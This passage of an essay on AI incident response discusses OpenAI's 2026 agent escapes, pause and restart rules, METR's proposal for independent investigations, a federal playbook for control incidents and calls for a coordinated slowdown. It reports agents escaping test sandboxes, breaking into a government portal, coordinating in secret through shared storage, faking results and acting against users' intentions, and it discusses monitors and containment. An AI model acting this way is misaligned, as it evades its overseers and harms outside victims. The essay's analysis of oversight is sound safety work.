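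This reverses the burden of proof. In June the test kept running because nobody had shown that it had to stop, whereas under the new rule doubt is enough to stop it. But the rule works only if responders judge an alert by what the agent did, regardless of which test it came from. A responder who traces an alert to an authorised hacking test may dismiss it as a false alarm, since hacking is what the test is for. Yet the June alert was accurate, because agents were scanning OpenAI's own network.

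With its planned severity levels, OpenAI could decide in advance how to respond to a warning, because each level would have its own response. The levels would cover agents that try to get around boundaries, coordinate without permission, or defeat another company's security controls. For training runs, OpenAI plans separate thresholds for behaviour it must contain at once, behaviour it can correct during the run, and behaviour it must correct before the next run.

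The plan also calls for OpenAI to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Specifying who approves a restart would have mattered in July, when tests resumed within two days of the outage. People at OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and someone who had to approve the restart personally would have had a reason to ask about that.

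Nolan describes the 30-minute limit as triggering an automatic pause, but OpenAI says people decide whether to pause. In August, OpenAI was still building the system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

The escape on 20 September tested these arrangements. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but staff stopped the training by hand only two and a half hours later. If the alert was severe enough to page someone and nobody had cleared it, the rule called for a pause about two hours earlier. OpenAI had been slower in July both to notice trouble and to stop it. Agents had been misbehaving for weeks by the time an alert exposed the intrusion, and staff then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests.

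### The case for learning through deployment

People who want to keep systems running while they repair them argue that real use reveals failures that no laboratory test would find, and that it's better to find them now, while models are too weak to do much damage. They add that if a careful developer stops, it learns nothing and a less careful one takes the lead. OpenAI's iterative deployment is based on this reasoning.

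The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention. He quotes a former colleague as saying that an alarm does more than a lock to keep burglars out of a house. A model that refuses too readily annoys honest users, so developers can't make refusals very strict. A monitor can flag far more, because a false alarm only takes up an investigator's time. Developers can then learn from real deployment and may spot unfamiliar dangers before they cause large-scale damage. Barak also expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he thinks lessons from today's models will still be useful.

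Barak doesn't think safety will take care of itself. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. Barak argues that AI developers don't have that long. Aviation also had an advantage in learning from accidents, because even a terrible crash left the industry intact and able to investigate.

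The incidents of 2026 give this side some support. OpenAI learned that its agents would use shared storage as a message board, which it had not anticipated, and both companies traced some of the misbehaviour to flaws in training that they could work on. No physical injuries have been reported. But Barak's argument depends on detecting problems in time, and OpenAI did not discover until August that an agent had broken into an Australian government portal in June.

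### The case against relying on incidents

Learning from incidents works only if the developer and everyone else survive each one. A company can refund a wrong payment, but it can't recall a model that has copied itself to computers nobody can find. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It describes the possible consequences as catastrophic.

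METR's May 2026 report on the strongest internal models documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, none of them catastrophic. By the 3/n rule, the chance that the next such incident will be a catastrophe could still be as high as about 7%. Even if the chance were 1% per incident, a developer that planned to learn from another 44 incidents would have about a 36% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.99^44).

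The real chance for incidents like those 44 is surely far lower, because many involved things like faked results, which were very unlikely to destroy anything. Parekh, citing Axios, reports that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. The average episode in that larger group is very mild, but the average is a poor guide to the worst case, and all these episodes came from models less capable than the ones that will follow.

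Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that security measures will be useless against AI that is rapidly improving itself, so better sandboxes today would help little when it matters most. He writes that if experts disagreed about a bridge's safety the way they disagree about AI's chance of destroying civilisation, someone would close the bridge immediately.

Those who argue for keeping a particular system running would have to show the most harm its next failure could cause, not just that the last one was mild. They would also have to show that they detect failures quickly and finish repairs before a more capable model arrives. The support assistant's owner can do much of this for refunds, because the assistant pays from an account that never holds more than $10,000. Nobody has done this for a highly capable model that can reach the internet without its production safeguards.

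Those who want to stop the work would have to explain how this system, with the access it has, could credibly cause irreversible harm. They would also have to show that stopping reduces the danger and doesn't just pass the work to a less careful company. Finally, they need to say what evidence would let the work resume, because stopping without such a condition would be a ban.

The first side has the better case for most agents that businesses use today, once the owner has set firm limits on access, but the second does for tests like OpenAI's in July, where the agents' reach had no known limit.

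### Independent investigations

A developer that restarts after a failure without knowing the cause can only guess whether its repair was the right one. METR therefore wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal.

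Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes that investigators could start with a narrower inquiry and publish the basic facts sooner.

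That timetable is awkward for a company deciding whether to restart. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, about as long as a full investigation might need to get started. A company could restart low-risk work after the short investigation and hold back the riskiest work until the full investigation ends, much as Anthropic did with its training environments.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI was considerably narrower than the one it had proposed, and even the proposal concentrates on the model. To learn why staff let the June test run, an investigator would have to ask about budgets, responsibilities and who had heard about the May warnings. Those questions belong in the same investigation, because retraining the model will not help if the next warning also goes to someone who can't act on it.

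*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, for investigations. The critics ask why the companies don't use established security and incident response firms. A company needs both kinds of group after an incident like July's, because security firms are better at tracing an intruder through a network, while METR and Redwood know more about why a model behaves as it does.

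### The federal playbook

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives guidance on agents that go beyond their instructions. It lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The government currently uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

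The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. By that definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident on 26 May, when its agents first got onto the internet. It did not have to wait until an outsider was harmed to recognise one.

The definition leaves out prompt injection, because an agent that obeys a thief's hidden message is following an instruction. If the office assistant pays a thief for that reason, the company has an ordinary security incident, which a plan for control incidents may not cover.

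The agencies want developers to write down how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate enforcement of those responses, score incidents and near misses by severity, and hold drills. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. After an incident, developers should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks. That would make a company less likely to drift into accepting a risk that no senior person had considered.

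The agencies warn developers not to rely solely on other AI systems as monitors, but this advice will be hard to follow. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to watch their models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to Johnson recommend combining AI monitors with human oversight and technical controls. A network block, for instance, doesn't depend on anyone reading the agent's reasoning.

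The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) objects that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance includes practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and receiving reports from outsiders. But all ten of its practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to hear from the developer. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach that its security team had already logged, and a developer could do the same today without breaking any rule in the guidance.

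### Whether one company can slow down alone

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Others make the same argument about countries, fearing that an American pause would give China the lead.

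This is a strong objection to a long halt by one company, but a much weaker one to a short or partial halt. A two-week pause takes up less than 4% of a year, and Anthropic itself paused some training about five months after withdrawing the promise. The objection also assumes that the company that keeps competing is the careful one. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, so none of them can simply assume this about itself.

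The usual proposal for longer pauses is that companies and countries slow down together. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

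OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that Sam Altman had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in thezvi, calculates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed, using LinkedIn for the staff numbers. Many of the best-known researchers signed.

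Soares considers the letter too soft about the danger. thezvi partly agrees, but thinks the vagueness was needed to get so many signatures. Other supporters of a slowdown distrust government to bring one about. One commentator whom thezvi quotes approved of OpenAI's August pause and of voluntary slowdowns generally, especially without regulation, on the grounds that people who understand the technology and can adapt quickly should make the decisions. Adler's objection applies here, since outsiders can't rely on a slowdown that a company may end whenever it likes.

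Fortune (2026) reports that some experts suggest an agreement like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them. Dean Ball, who signed the letter and works at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, mentions antitrust law, which may stop competitors from agreeing to slow down. The signatories concede that the world lacks the tools to do any of this today.

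The US government has already made companies suspend or delay individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in summer 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They also concerned who could use finished models, whereas the letter is about how fast companies develop new ones.
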